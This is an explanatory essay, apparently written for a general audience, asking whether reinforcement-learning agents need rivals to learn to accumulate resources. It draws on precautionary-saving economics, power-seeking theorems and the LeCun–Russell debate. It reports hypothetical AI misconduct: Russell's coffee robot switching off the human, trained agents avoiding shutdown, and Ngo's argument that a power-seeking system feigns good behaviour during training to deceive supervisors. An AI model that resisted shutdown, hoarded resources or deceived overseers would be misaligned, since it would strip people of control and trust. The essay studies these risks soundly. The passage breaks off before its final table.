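# Do AI agents need rivals to learn to accumulate resources? Competitive, solitary and cooperative training compared

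## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. These agents may become acquisitive, meaning they tend to gather or hold more resources than their present task requires. AI safety researchers have worried about this tendency since the 2000s, because a capable agent that amasses money, energy or computing power could do harm even if its task is harmless. They disagree about where the tendency would come from.

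Suppose an agent lives alone on an island and needs one sack of grain a season. Each season its field yields either two sacks or none, with equal chance. If the agent eats whatever it harvests, it goes hungry in half of all seasons. If it stores the second sack, it goes hungry only when the harvest fails and the store is empty, which happens less often. Storing grain therefore helps the agent even without rivals. If neighbours could raid the store, the agent might do best to store more, so that some grain remains after a raid. It might also do best to store less, since a full store attracts raiders, or to raid the neighbours first.

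The question is whether rivals are necessary for an agent to learn to accumulate resources, and whether an uncertain future is sufficient. If a lone agent learned to fill its bin, that would show that rivals are not necessary and an uncertain future is sufficient, at least on islands like this one, where grain keeps and the agent lives long enough to eat it. A lone agent that never stored anything would settle much less, because its harvests might never fail, or its training might have stopped before it found a use for the bin.

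The two conditions also overlap, because rivals create uncertainty. Rats that eat a third of the bin in one season out of five pose the same problem as raiders who take a third just as often. Raiders pose a different problem only when they respond to what the agent does, for instance by coming more often when the bin is full or staying away when the agent guards it.

### One learner and several

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), defines by five elements. The first two are a set of states and a set of actions. On the island, a state consists of the season, the condition of the field and the number of sacks in the bin, and the actions are harvest, eat and store. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A reward function assigns a number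 to each transition. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and learning means improving the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later.

The discount factor, γ, matters a good deal for storing. With γ at 0.9, a meal ten seasons away counts about a third as much as a meal today; with γ at 0.99, it counts about nine tenths as much. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) also interprets γ as the agent's chance of surviving each step, with a 1 − γ chance of permanently entering a "death" state without reward. An agent with γ at 0.9 then lives ten steps on average. Uncertainty about the next harvest is a reason to keep reserves, but uncertainty about living to eat them is a reason not to.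 An experimenter who picks a low γ may therefore rule out long-term storing before training begins.

When several agents act in one environment, the model becomes a Markov game. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which each agent has its own actions and reward, and the rewards and the next state depend on all the agents' actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The island is usually not zero-sum, since both neighbours may eat well, and both may starve if they strip the field.

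If all the other agents follow fixed policies, the game reduces to an ordinary decision process for the one that learns. Single-agent training therefore means that only one agent learns and nothing else in the environment adapts to it. Training on an island with scripted raiders, who come on the same schedule whatever the agent does, still counts as single-agent training. A fair comparison has to distinguish three situations: an agent alone, an agent among others that do not learn, and an agent among others that do.

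Self-play is the most common way to supply opponents that learn. The agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) traces the method from the board-game programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero to the video games *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2*. Population-based training runs many agents at once, replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones, and varies their settings during training. Some authors use the term differently. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), it means training one agent to do well on average with a varied population of partners, without replacing worse agents with copies of better ones.

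A shared reward is a single number, computed from the whole group's result, that every member receives. In the grain case, an agent with a shared reward earns nothing by moving a sack from a neighbour's bin to its own unless the move improves the group's result.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 guide to the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, points out that the reward an agent earns against its training opponents depends on both sides and so does not measure the agent's policy alone, except in games where all players receive the same payoff. The same must be true of the grain an agent accumulates in self-play. An agent may end training with a full bin because it learned to store grain, or because its opponents never learned to steal it. To tell which, an experimenter has to place the trained agent beside unfamiliar neighbours, or alone on the island,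 and see whether it keeps filling the bin.

### Saving, conserving, appropriation and exclusion

A full bin can come about in several ways, and ordinary words such as "hoarding" blur them.

Saving means keeping one's own stock for later use, as when an agent harvests two sacks of grain, eats one and stores the other. Conserving means leaving a shared or growing stock unharvested so that it can regrow, as when the agent leaves some grain standing to seed next year's field. Both provide for the future, but the saver ends the season with more grain in hand than the conserver, so a researcher who counts only sacks gathered would score the conserver as planning ahead less.

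Appropriation means taking resources that others hold or would otherwise have used. An agent can do this by raiding a neighbour's bin or, without any contact, by cutting a common field before the neighbour gets there. Such a field is a common-pool resource, a stock that many can draw on and that each user's harvest reduces for the rest. Exclusion means keeping others away from a resource, whether or not one uses it. An agent that fences the field and lets half of it rot has excluded its neighbours without saving anything.

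These distinctions answer part of the question. An agent that is alone cannot appropriate or exclude, so those two behaviours require the presence of others by definition. The others need not learn, since an agent can rob a scripted neighbour. Whether saving and conserving require others is an open question. An agent can also learn one of these without the other. If its neighbours strip the field each autumn, for example, it may learn to save more and conserve less, because they will take whatever it leaves standing.

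Many experiments measure only one of the four, and the design of the reward often determines which. Suppose an agent is rewarded as soon as it steps on a square with grain, and the grain then vanishes. This environment cannot show storing, because it has no bin and no later point at which a stock would be useful. The agent will gather as fast as it can, but this is not evidence of greed, because it takes only what the task rewards. The same environment can still show conserving, if grain regrows only where some remains, and it can show agents driving one another off a patch. For storing to appear, the state has to include a stock that persists, and the reward has to come from using that stock some time after the agent has collected it.

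### Where a drive to accumulate would come from

The dispute behind this question became public in September 2019, when the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and said it does not supply the goal. In their view, humans confuse the two because intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors and helped them reproduce. They argued that natural selection gave organisms a survival instinct, but that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve one.

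Zador and LeCun supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over access to them. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun again argued that a desire to dominate has to be hardwired and is specific to social species, such as baboons and wolves.

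Translated to the island, this is close to the view that rivals are necessary, with selection as the means by which rivalry leaves its mark. The translation is loose, however. The article is about domination and survival, and it has nothing on stored goods. A solitary animal with nobody to dominate may still have every reason to put food by for the winter. There is also a gap in the logic. If natural selection produced the drive in animals, it does not follow that nothing else can produce it. (Others dispute the premise as well, and expect AI systems to undergo a selection of their own.)

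The opposing view was by then more than ten years old. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) had argued that almost any goal gives a sufficiently advanced system reason to protect itself and to acquire resources. The paper calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The argument for resources is that space, time, matter and free energy help with almost everything, so a system with almost any aim does better with more of them. Omohundro also gives competition a role. A talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes how competitors in markets and in nature exploit irrational behaviour and so weed it out. But this pressure removes only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could remove the others too, without a rival to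 expose them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom also considered a case close to the empty island, a superintelligence without a competitive social world. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that such an agent would stop at some modest level of resources, even though people accumulate wealth largely for social reasons such as status, mates and influence. Spare resources could give the machine more computation, backups and defences, and with mature technology they would take very little effort to get. Even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32.

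That argument depends heavily on resources being easy to acquire. Bostrom grants that the paperclip agent keeps going only so long as acquiring more has no relevant downside, and that agents without easy means of acquisition may often find it not worth the effort. He also argues that competition with equals can make accumulation pointless, for instance when the others have already taken everything within reach. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that a system prefers to acquire resources early because it can then use them for longer and can stop others from using them, and only the second reason requires other agents. Later work proved versions of the convergence claim for agents that are alone in their environment, under stated conditions.

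The two camps argued in a public Facebook thread under LeCun's link to the article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered a toy decision process in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the environment has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button. The coffee reward is enough to produce this result, without any built-in hatred or instinct to survive. Russell's October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, extends the point to resources, which he says a machine will seek as a subgoal of whatever objective its designers give it.

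The example is mathematically sound, provided that pressing the button has a smaller downside than the risk it removes. It shows that a motive to remove threats can arise without natural selection, but not that it can arise without others, because the threat is another person. The example also doesn't involve accumulating anything.

LeCun questioned the derivation's importance more than the derivation itself. He argued that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be foolish to leave safeguards out of the objective or to leave themselves no way of adding them later. He also argued that subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, because otherwise solitary animals like orangutans would also show the urge to dominate. The coffee point is the most useful here because it ties the motive to the length of the task.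 An agent that needs one sack, once, has no use for a bin. Bostrom's paperclip checker partly answers this point, but only if the agent gives up almost nothing to acquire resources.

Zador asked who had established that switching off the human was optimal, since humans might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the one that fetches coffee. Russell answered that it was optimal in the problem as defined, and compared the objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador replied that someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural choice.

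Russell and Zador were each right about a different question. Russell had shown that in some environments, seizing control helps an agent achieve an ordinary goal. Zador doubted that such environments are common once other parties can retaliate. Neither point establishes what an agent would learn, because training may never find the best available policy, and an agent may keep a habit that helped during training in an environment where it no longer does.

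## Why a lone agent would save and keep its options open

Russell's coffee robot had a person to guard against, but two bodies of theory deal with an agent that is alone. Since the 1960s, economists have studied why a household with an uncertain income saves more than one with a sure income, and their basic model contains one household and no competitor. Since 2019, AI researchers have proved theorems about agents that keep their options open, also with a single agent in the environment. The economic work is about stored goods, while the AI theorems are about what an agent can still do, although people sometimes cite them as if they were about resources.

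### Saving against an uncertain income

Economists use the term "precautionary saving" for the extra saving an agent does because its future income is uncertain. Leland (1968), in *Saving and Uncertainty*, studied it in a two-period model.

Suppose an agent starts with 10 units of food, stores s of them and eats the rest. Tomorrow it receives an income of Y units, which it may not know in advance, and eats that plus whatever it stored. Its reward for eating c units is u(c), which economists call utility. Marginal utility, written u′(c), is the extra reward from eating slightly more. Storing one more small unit costs the agent u′(10 − s) today and brings it u′(Y + s) tomorrow. Because Y is uncertain, the agent has to go by the expected value of that gain, written E. If the gain exceeds the cost it should store more, and if the cost exceeds the gain it should store less. At the best amount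 the two are equal:

u′(10 − s) = E[u′(Y + s)]

An agent that cannot borrow must keep s at zero or above, so if it would prefer to consume some of tomorrow's income today, it stores nothing.

If a gamble with the same average replaces a sure income, the left side of the equation stays the same. The right side rises if marginal utility is convex, meaning that it falls steeply when food is short and flattens out when food is plentiful. A shortfall then raises the value of an extra unit by more than an equal windfall lowers it, so the average value rises and the agent stores more. In 1990 the economist Miles Kimball named this property prudence and measured its strength by −u‴/u″, the negative of the ratio of utility's third derivative to its second. Prudence is different from risk aversion. A risk-averse agent has falling marginal utility and would accept a lower average income to avoid the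 gamble, but Leland showed that risk aversion alone does not make it save.

A small calculation shows how uncertainty about tomorrow's food leads the agent to save. The figures follow from the equation above, with no discounting and free storage, and are not from a published study. Take logarithmic utility, where u(c) = ln c and u′(c) = 1/c, and suppose the agent has 10 units today. If tomorrow will certainly bring another 10, it saves nothing and eats 10 on both days. Now suppose tomorrow brings 5 or 15 with equal chance. If the agent saves nothing, its marginal utility is 0.100 today, while tomorrow it is 0.200 in the bad case and 0.067 in the good one, an average of 0.133. The agent therefore stores about 1.12 units, the amount at which marginal utility today equals its expected value tomorrow. It would store the same amount if tomorrow were certain to bring only 7.75. If tomorrow instead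 brings 1 or 19 with equal chance, it stores about 3.09.

The result is different with quadratic utility. Let u(c) = c − c²/40, so that u′(c) = 1 − c/20, which is linear. An extra unit tomorrow is worth 0.75 in the bad case and 0.25 in the good one. The average is 0.50, the same as with a sure income of 10, so the agent saves 0 whether tomorrow's income is risky or certain. It still dislikes the risk, and would accept a sure income of about 8.82 instead of the gamble.

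A third kind of reward, common in reinforcement learning, gives one point for every unit eaten. Marginal utility is then constant, so an agent that discounts future rewards at all should eat everything at once, however erratic its income. An uncertain future is therefore enough to produce saving under some reward functions but not others. An experimenter who uses this reward and sees no saving has learned very little about whether agents need rivals.

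The condition is looser than the two-day example suggests, because over a longer life a limit on borrowing can give the agent a reason to save as a precaution even if its reward function alone does not. Suppose the quadratic agent has a third day with a sure income of 10, and can still store food but not borrow. It can spread the surplus from a good second day over the second and third days, but after a bad second day it cannot bring any of the third day's food forward. This makes food on the second day worth more on average, so the agent now stores about 0.71 units on the first day. If it could borrow freely, it would store nothing. Few training environments let an agent borrow apples, so in a long episode saving may still increase the agent's reward even when the reward function seems not to favour it. The flat point per apple is an exception, because the agent then gains nothing from evening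 out consumption.

Impatience reduces saving. With a discount factor γ, the right side of the equation becomes γE[u′(Y + s)]. At γ = 0.9, the logarithmic agent facing the gamble between 5 and 15 stores 0.70 units instead of 1.12, and at γ = 0.75 or below it stores nothing. Spoilage also reduces saving. If a quarter of stored food rots overnight, even a perfectly patient agent in this example stores none.

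| Agent | Saves if tomorrow brings 10 | Saves if tomorrow brings 5 or 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility, no discounting | 0 | 1.12 |
| Logarithmic utility, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Logarithmic utility, γ = 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic utility, no discounting | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic utility, third day with income 10, no borrowing | 0 | 0.71 |

Over many periods, impatience and prudence can balance. *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997), by the economist Christopher Carroll, describes consumers who face substantial income risk and are impatient enough that they would run down their savings if their income were certain. They add to their savings when these are low, because a loss of income would hurt them badly, and spend when their savings are high, because the danger is smaller and they are still impatient. An agent of this kind saves up to a certain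 level and then stops. It is acquisitive in the sense used here, since it holds more than it needs today, but unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, it has a reason to stop.

Whether uncertainty gives an agent a reason to save also depends on what it is uncertain about. Janiak and Rojas King (2024) show in *Do prudent consumers save against inflation risk?* that prudence is not enough to make a consumer save when the price of goods is uncertain. With logarithmic utility, for example, a consumer who spends M at price P buys M/P goods and gets utility ln(M/P) = ln M − ln P. Saving cannot change the price term, so uncertainty about the price does not change the best amount to save. Similarly, uncertainty about how much grain it will harvest gives an agent a reason to store some, while uncertainty about how filling each sack will be may not. Risks to the store itself, such as rot or theft, differ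 from both because they also lower the return on storing.

All of these results describe the best policy for an agent that already knows the odds. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains how they relate to learning. Economists usually solve saving problems by dynamic programming, which calculates the value of every state from known probabilities and rewards. Reinforcement learning uses only sampled experience to try to solve the same equation, the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The best policy is therefore the same for both, so the theory shows what a successful learner should converge to. Rawat warns, though, that reinforcement learning can settle on a worse policy without any sign that it has done so. Experiments are needed to show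 whether learners discover saving by trial and error.

### Keeping options open

Precautionary saving starts from a particular reward function. The power-seeking theorems start from ignorance about the reward function, and ask what an agent would do under most of the goals it might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

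POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, γ is the discount factor, and R is a reward function that assigns a reward R(s) to every state. V\*(s) is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy could collect under R, starting from s. E takes the average over many possible reward functions, drawn from a distribution that the theorist chooses. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The remaining rewards begin one step later and have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore gives an average reward per step. POWER measures how well the agent could do, on average, at a randomly drawn goal, rather than how well it is doing at its current one.

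Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end collects the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent is instead in one of two connected rooms, and can stay or cross at each step, it can settle in the room with the higher reward. The larger of the two rewards averages 2/3, so each room has a POWER of 2/3. With n rooms, all one step apart, POWER is n/(n + 1). POWER also depends on what the agent can do in each room. If there are two rooms and the agent must leave the second as soon as it has visited, the first room's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

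Turner and colleagues count reward functions to predict behaviour, because POWER alone does not predict it. Suppose an agent has one sack of grain and there are three possible endings: it eats the sack today, it eats the sack tomorrow, or the sack is never eaten. If the agent keeps the sack today, the last two endings are still possible. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three endings in six ways. Eating today is best in two of them, and keeping the sack is best in the other four. Any reward function that favours eating today can be turned into two that favour waiting by swapping its rewards.

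Turner and colleagues prove a general version for decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, and the agent can reach each set of states only by taking the corresponding action. Then, at any discount factor, the different ways of swapping rewards between states favour the action with more futures at least as often as the other. The paper also shows that agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future tend to end up in the larger of two comparable sets of states. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so under most reward functions such an agent avoids it.

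The proofs assume an agent that sees the whole state and follows the best possible policy. They also give equal weight to all rearrangements of a reward function, although designers do not choose reward functions at random. The paper includes an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. It only conjectures the claim most relevant here, that agents with γ near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

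A majority of possible goals can favour keeping a reserve even when the goal that someone actually trains for does not. In the sack example, one of the two orders that favour eating today gives 10 for eating today, 5 for eating tomorrow and 0 for not eating, which is the goal of an ordinary hungry agent with some impatience. In two of the four orders that favour keeping the sack, the agent most wants the grain to go uneaten.

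In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a reward function, and call it retargetable if changing the setting can redirect the choice. If every setting that leads to outcome set A can be rearranged in n distinct ways that lead to set B, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In their Pac-Man example, A is dying to a ghost and B contains two endings that the player can reach only by surviving, so at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death.

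The theorem covers many procedures, including a simple learner that tries out actions and then keeps using the best one it has found, and a procedure that ignores its goal and picks an ending at random. The random procedure usually ends up in the larger set only because that set is larger, so a "tendency" in this sense need not involve any motive. The theorem does not cover a procedure that always makes the same choice.

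A learner may also be too weak to find the alternatives. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with traps and treasure, leaving the first room gives access to far more possible screens than staying in it. But the deep learning method DQN never learned to leave that room, so changing the item rewards can't send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect by changing rewards, because they explore more, but they call the extension to advanced real-world agents speculative. They also warn against assuming that a trained network maximises its reward. Reward shapes the network during training, but the network may not pursue reward in new situations.

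In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives the agent some goal, and consider all the goals under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Several goals can usually fit that behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

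Their proof concerns an agent in a new situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown. Training does not constrain the rewards its goal assigns to states it never visited. If the agent accepts shutdown under one of the goals that fit its training, the shutdown state must carry a higher reward than any other state it could return to often enough. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of those other states produces a goal that still fits the training but makes the agent avoid shutdown. With n such states, each goal that accepts shutdown has n counterparts that avoid it, so n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals lead to avoidance, or 90 per cent when n is nine. "Often enough" means that the discounted visits add up to more than one. At γ = 0.9, any state that the agent can reach for certain within 22 steps and then stay in qualifies, while at γ = 0.5 only a state one step away does.

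This result applies to trained agents only under strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from the goals that fit its training. There must also be finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards and a high discount factor, and the agent must be unable to get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The result depends most on the random choice of goal. If training favours some kinds of goal, such as those that value unfamiliar states about as much as similar familiar ones, the proportion could be quite different. The theorem is also about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without owning anything.

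### Whether usefulness leads to pursuit

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) tests the idea in a more general setting. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. Its goal is a utility function drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In Tarsney's definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one branch offers everything another offers and something more, an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to take it. If the branch widens that range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

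In most real choices, though, each option closes off something. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can cover all such choices and still predict what random agents choose. The proof uses two branches. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. On one branch, the agent can veto one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. On the other, it can promote one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers to promote it, which gives an expected utility of 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which branch is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants.

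Tarsney has a good reply to this result. The problem does not arise for an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that position is better than nearly every alternative for nearly every goal. In a world of many comparably strong parties, nobody gets close to such a position, so the theory predicts much less. Contrary to the usual worry about rivals, then, the theorem if anything applies better to an agent that has an environment to itself, as long as chance events such as weather do not limit its control the way opponents would. Experimenters also have a simpler reply. The ranking fails because the agent's goal is unknown, but an experimenter who wrote the reward function can work out directly whether storing resources increases reward.

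The philosopher David Thorstad objects to a different step, Bostrom's move from the claim that certain things would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue them. Thorstad distinguishes these claims in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Agents have several goals, and the theorems do not show that they will sacrifice their other goals for power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity.

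This objection is serious when applied to claims about catastrophe, but much weaker when applied to a lone agent storing grain. The bank robber has to take money from somebody, whereas on an empty island the only drawbacks to storing more grain are the effort and the meals forgone. Thorstad himself grants that most people pursue money to some degree, and the question here requires only modest accumulation.

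Other writers have tried to explain why an agent would come to pursue power that is useful to it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), expects systems that plan strategically towards flawed objectives to have an incentive to seek power by default. He considers the view that people seek power because evolution selected for it, but replies that the case for AI power-seeking rests on the usefulness of power, not on an analogy with humans. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, that engineers may succeed in training the tendency away because, unlike evolution, they would be trying to. Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that training would reinforce such goals. They reason that a system that wants power and expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour will behave well in training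 and earn high reward, which strengthens the goals behind its good behaviour. This would explain how the motive survives training, but not how it first arises. It also depends on a supervisor the system has reason to deceive, so it does not apply to an agent on its own.

Thorstad's 2026 paper also objects to counting reward functions. An agent acts on the values it has, so it may matter little that most rearrangements of those values would make it act differently. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he was never close to becoming one. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the best available answer, because it rearranges only the values that training left open. Thorstad can still reply that a capable learner would fill these in sensibly from what it has already learned. Which of them is right is an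 empirical question about how trained networks generalise.

In another argument, which is harder to answer, he replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. By the same counting, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. With independent random rewards, a dead end has a POWER of 0.5, while a Dreamland of 99 connected states has 0.99. Either this trivial change to the environment removes the danger, or a sensible agent treats all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. A defender of the theorems can reasonably give similar states similar rewards, but the conclusion then depends on which differences between states affect the agent's reward.

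### Having options and holding goods

A stock of goods often gives an agent options, and Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might extend what it can do in every direction. He calls the connection tenuous, though, because it assumes that resources help with any goal. The connection is weaker still for a decision to save. An extra sack of food adds to an agent's options if the agent gives up nothing to get or store it and can throw it away. But an agent that saves a sack gives up eating it today, so saving opens some futures and closes others. The simple result, which requires one choice to keep every option the other offers, therefore does not apply, and whether the agent saves depends on the shape of its reward function.

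An agent can also have options without holding any goods. An agent in the middle of an empty grid is closer, on average, to the other squares than an agent in the corner, so it has more POWER, although neither holds anything. An agent may also gain options by giving up goods, as when it trades grain for a boat. Ranking two agents by POWER may therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by the goods they hold.

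Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can move between two states in a single step, in both directions and without fail, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can take a tool from a shed or put it back in one step. At γ = 0.99, having the tool in hand adds at most 0.01 to its POWER, so a patient agent gains almost nothing by holding what it can always fetch. The bound no longer applies if the shed might be empty or locked when the agent returns, and carrying the tool can then be worth a lot. Likewise, in the saving model, an agent that is sure to get 10 units of food tomorrow has no reason to store any today. In both cases, the agent has much reason to hold something only if it might be unable to get it later, whether because a lock has rusted shut or because a thief has taken it.

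## How rivals change what it pays to accumulate

A learning agent faces the same problem whether it loses its tools to a rusted lock or to a thief, as long as the losses are equally frequent and the thief's rule never changes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* proves this in general. If every other agent follows a fixed policy, one can average over their actions to find the probability of each next state and the expected reward for each of the learner's own actions. The result is an ordinary single-agent decision process, and its best policy is the learner's best response to the others. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise states that opponents with a fixed policy "can be considered part of the world" and that standard single-agent learning is enough.

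A fixed policy can still react to what the learner does. Raiders who come more often when the bin is full are following a fixed rule, and a lone agent would face the same problem if a full bin drew more rats. Raiders may also remember past raids and stay away for two seasons after a guard drives them off. Their memory is then part of the state. If the learner cannot observe it, the problem is still a single-agent one, but with hidden information, like farming without knowing how much water is in the soil.

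The equivalence fails once the others learn too. If raiders change their policy during training, the same action in the same state has different results early and late in the run. An agent may learn to hide its grain in the north shed because raiders search the south one, then lose it when they learn to search the north. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, is no longer guaranteed to converge on the best policy, because the values it estimates keep changing. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) warns that single-agent methods can fail when an opponent adapts to the history of play.

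Rivals that don't learn can also change what an agent learns, because their presence allows rewards based on comparison. An impatient agent that earns one point per sack eaten should store nothing. If it earns a point for ending the year with a fuller bin than its neighbour, it should store whatever it needs to stay ahead, even if its harvest never fails. If the neighbour has the same reward and also learns, the amount needed to stay ahead keeps rising until neither can store more.

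Rivals also own things that an agent can take. This too has a solitary equivalent, because a neighbour who never guards its bin is mathematically the same as a bush that refills with berries. An experimenter could build a solitary environment with such a bush and a reward for beating a moving target, but most solitary tasks have nothing like either.

### Theft from the store and theft from the harvest

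In the saving example, how much an agent should store depends heavily on what rivals can take. The agent has logarithmic utility and 10 units of food today, and expects 5 or 15 units tomorrow with equal probability. Without rivals, it stores 1.12 units as a precaution. The figures below extend that calculation, again assuming no discounting or spoilage, and do not come from a published study.

Suppose rivals will take a fraction f of whatever the agent stores. Each stored unit then yields only 1 − f units tomorrow, and the best amount to store satisfies

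u′(10 − s) = (1 − f) · E[u′(Y + (1 − f)s)]

If rivals take 10 per cent of the store, the agent stores about 0.75 units instead of 1.12. If they take 25 per cent or more, it stores nothing. Random raids have much the same effect as a steady loss. If raiders take the whole store one time in ten and nothing otherwise, the agent stores about 0.70 units.

Raiders are a stronger deterrent to saving when the share they take grows with the size of the store. If they take 10 per cent of a one-unit store, 20 per cent of a two-unit store, and so on in proportion, the agent stores about 0.62 units and loses about 6 per cent of them. If it lost 6 per cent however much it stored, it would store about 0.9 units. It stores less in the first case because each extra unit raises the share stolen from the whole store.

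If the rivals cannot reach the store but take half of tomorrow's harvest, the agent will get only 2.5 or 7.5 units tomorrow, so it stores about 2.90 today, more than twice as much as when it was alone. An agent certain to get 5 units tomorrow would store 2.5 to eat the same amount on both days, so only about 0.40 is a precaution against uncertainty. That is less than the original 1.12 because the gap between the agent's good and bad harvests has also halved, and it would already be storing 2.5 units without the uncertainty.

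Rivals can therefore reduce or increase saving, depending on whether they take from the store or from future income. A drought that halved the harvest would have the same effect as rivals who took half of it. Neither kind of theft gives the impatient agent that earns a flat point per unit a reason to save.

### Sharing a stock that regrows

A common-pool resource raises a different problem, because anyone can take what an agent leaves for later. The standard model is a fishery, which Levhari and Mirman (1980) devised in *The Great Fish War* to study disputes over fishing rights. Two users harvest one population of fish, and each takes account of the other's harvest. Masoudi and Santugini (2014) give the full solution in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*.

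Let x be the stock at the start of a season. The users harvest some of it and leave L, which grows to Lᵅ by the next season, where α lies between 0 and 1. Units are scaled so that an unfished stock settles at 1. A user who catches q receives a reward of ln q and discounts future rewards by γ per season.

With logarithmic reward, only percentage changes matter. If the stock is 1 per cent larger and everyone keeps taking the same share, this season's catch is 1 per cent larger, next season's is α per cent larger, and the one after that is α² per cent larger. Discounted by γ per season, the total benefit is 1 + αγ + (αγ)² + … = 1/(1 − αγ) times the benefit of a single catch that is 1 per cent larger.

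A user who takes slightly more gains 1/q in reward for each extra unit. That unit comes out of L and makes all later catches smaller, at a total cost of αγ/(1 − αγ) times 1/L. At the best catch the gain and the cost are equal:

1/q = αγ / ((1 − αγ)L)

Each user therefore catches q = L(1 − αγ)/(αγ). If there are N users, their N catches and the amount left must add up to x, which gives the fraction of the stock that they leave:

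L/x = αγ / (N(1 − αγ) + αγ)

The table shows the result for αγ = 0.9. The long-run stock also depends on α and γ separately, so the last column uses γ = 0.99 and α ≈ 0.91.

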